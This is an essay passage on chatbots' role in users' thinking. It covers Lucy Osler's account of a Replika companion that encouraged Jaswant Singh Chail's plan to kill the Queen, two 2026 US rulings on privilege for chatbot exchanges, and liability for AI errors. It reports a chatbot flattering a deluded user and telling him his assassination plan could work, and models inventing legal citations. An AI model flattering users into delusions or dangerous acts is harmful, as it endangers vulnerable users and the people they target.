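A chatbot can also lead a user astray when the false belief began with the user. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Lucy Osler of the University of Exeter argues that a person and a chatbot can sustain a delusion together. Her main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was an assassin like those in the *Star Wars* films, and for weeks he had discussed his plan with Sarai, his companion on the chatbot service Replika. The chatbot replied that it was impressed, that he was well trained, and that his plan could work. After his arrest, assessors judged that he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

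Osler thinks the chatbot helped Chail store and develop his plan, as a journal might have, while also seeming to be another person who agreed with him. People rely on others to confirm what is real. For example, someone who hears ringing may ask her partner whether he hears it too, and stop worrying about her ears if he does. Chail's chatbot appeared to give him this kind of confirmation.

But the chatbot knew about his life only from what he had told it. Osler gives a milder example, in which she asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother or instructing a lawyer. Such agreement is very weak evidence that a belief is true. Suppose a friend would agree with 80 per cent of Ilse's true suspicions about her supervisor and 20 per cent of her false ones. The friend's agreement then quadruples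 the odds that a suspicion is true. A chatbot that agreed with 95 per cent of both would leave the odds unchanged.

Cults and conspiracy groups also confirm people's delusions, but Osler argues that people have to find such a group and fit in with it, whereas a chatbot is always available and adapts to them.

Chail's case can't show that he would have stayed at home without the chatbot. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions, and Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement may have led Chail to act on his. The case can also be described as a product encouraging a deluded man, without claiming that his delusion extended into a phone. Osler accepts that her practical warnings still hold if a reader rejects her theory.

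A company can train a model to flatter less and to check public facts, but neither can check a user's account of a private conversation with her supervisor. Osler doubts that companies will discourage personal conversations, because such conversations build the attachment that keeps people using the product.

### Two rulings on the same day

On 10 February 2026, two US federal judges decided whether one side in a court case could see what the other had typed into a chatbot. The cases involved attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to seek or give legal advice, and the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

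Bradley Heppner, a business executive, pleaded not guilty to defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents, so prosecutors could read them.

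Judge Jed Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, which by itself ruled out attorney-client privilege. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to others, including government authorities. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. The work product doctrine did not protect the documents either, because Heppner had prepared them on his own and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

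Rakoff also considered a comparison very close to Otto's notebook. A client's private notes for her lawyer can be confidential, but Rakoff held that Heppner's were not, because he had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't create a privilege either, and that privileges depend on a trusting relationship between human beings.

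Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti decided the other case, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), in the Eastern District of Michigan. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself, was suing her former employer for discrimination, and the company demanded all documents and information about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti rejected the demand, according to *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss. He called the material Warner's "internal analysis and mental impressions", or "her thought process", and held that the work product doctrine protected it.

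The company argued that she had given up this protection by sharing the material with an AI service. Patti replied that a person loses it only by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to obtain it. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in ...". Under the company's theory, almost anyone who drafted a document with modern software would lose the protection.

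The rulings conflict less than the phrases "third party" and "tools, not persons" suggest. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. On work product, the written rule for civil cases such as Warner's protects material that a party prepares herself. That rule did not apply to Heppner's criminal case, and Rakoff read the doctrine as mainly protecting lawyers' thinking. But the judges did view chatbot use differently. Rakoff treated it as disclosure to Claude and the company behind it, while Patti thought the people running the chatbot didn't matter unless they were likely to pass the material to the other side.

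Neither judge held that a chatbot is part of its user's mind. Patti came closer, because he protected the exchanges as a record of Warner's thinking. But courts protect handwritten notes on the same ground without treating them as part of the writer's mind, so his ruling fits the embedded view just as well. Neither ruling binds other courts.

If Ilse downloaded a model and ran it on her own laptop, no company would receive what she typed. Part of Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality would then no longer apply, and her exchanges would look more like private notes. No company could change or withdraw her copy either. But the developer would still have chosen its training goals, so the model would not be as fully hers as Otto's notebook is his.

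### Who answers for a mistake

According to Rakoff, most published US decisions about generative AI concern lawyers who misused it. The best known is the 2023 New York case over court decisions ChatGPT had invented. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* explains that federal rules require anyone who files a legal argument to make sure existing law supports it. The New York judge wrote that a fake opinion is not existing law, and that relying on one abuses the adversary system. People who should know the risk still make similar mistakes. In April 2025, as Osler recounts, the law firm representing Anthropic used Claude to format its citations, and Claude introduced errors that came to light in court.

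The judge held the New York lawyers responsible even though they had no control over how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. That seems right, because they signed the argument and could have learned from a few minutes in a legal database that the cases they cited did not exist. The Air Canada tribunal held the airline responsible by much the same reasoning, since it had chosen to put a chatbot on its website and a customer could reasonably rely on what he read there.

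By this reasoning, the company that makes the model should answer for faults that only it could have caught. In April 2025 only OpenAI could have tested the update before release, and it wrote afterwards that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", though it was not admitting legal liability. If an unannounced update made the chatbot worse at questions about medicines, Ilse would have had no reason to trust it less that week, and it would be unfair to blame her for not noticing.

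How she describes the chatbot could affect her privacy and her share of the blame. If she persuaded a court that her exchanges with it were literally her own thoughts, she would have a better claim to keep them private, but she would find it harder to blame the company for a mistake in them. She avoids that difficulty by describing the chatbot as a tool, as Patti did. The notes she makes with it can then be hers, and the company can still be responsible for a fault in what it sold her.
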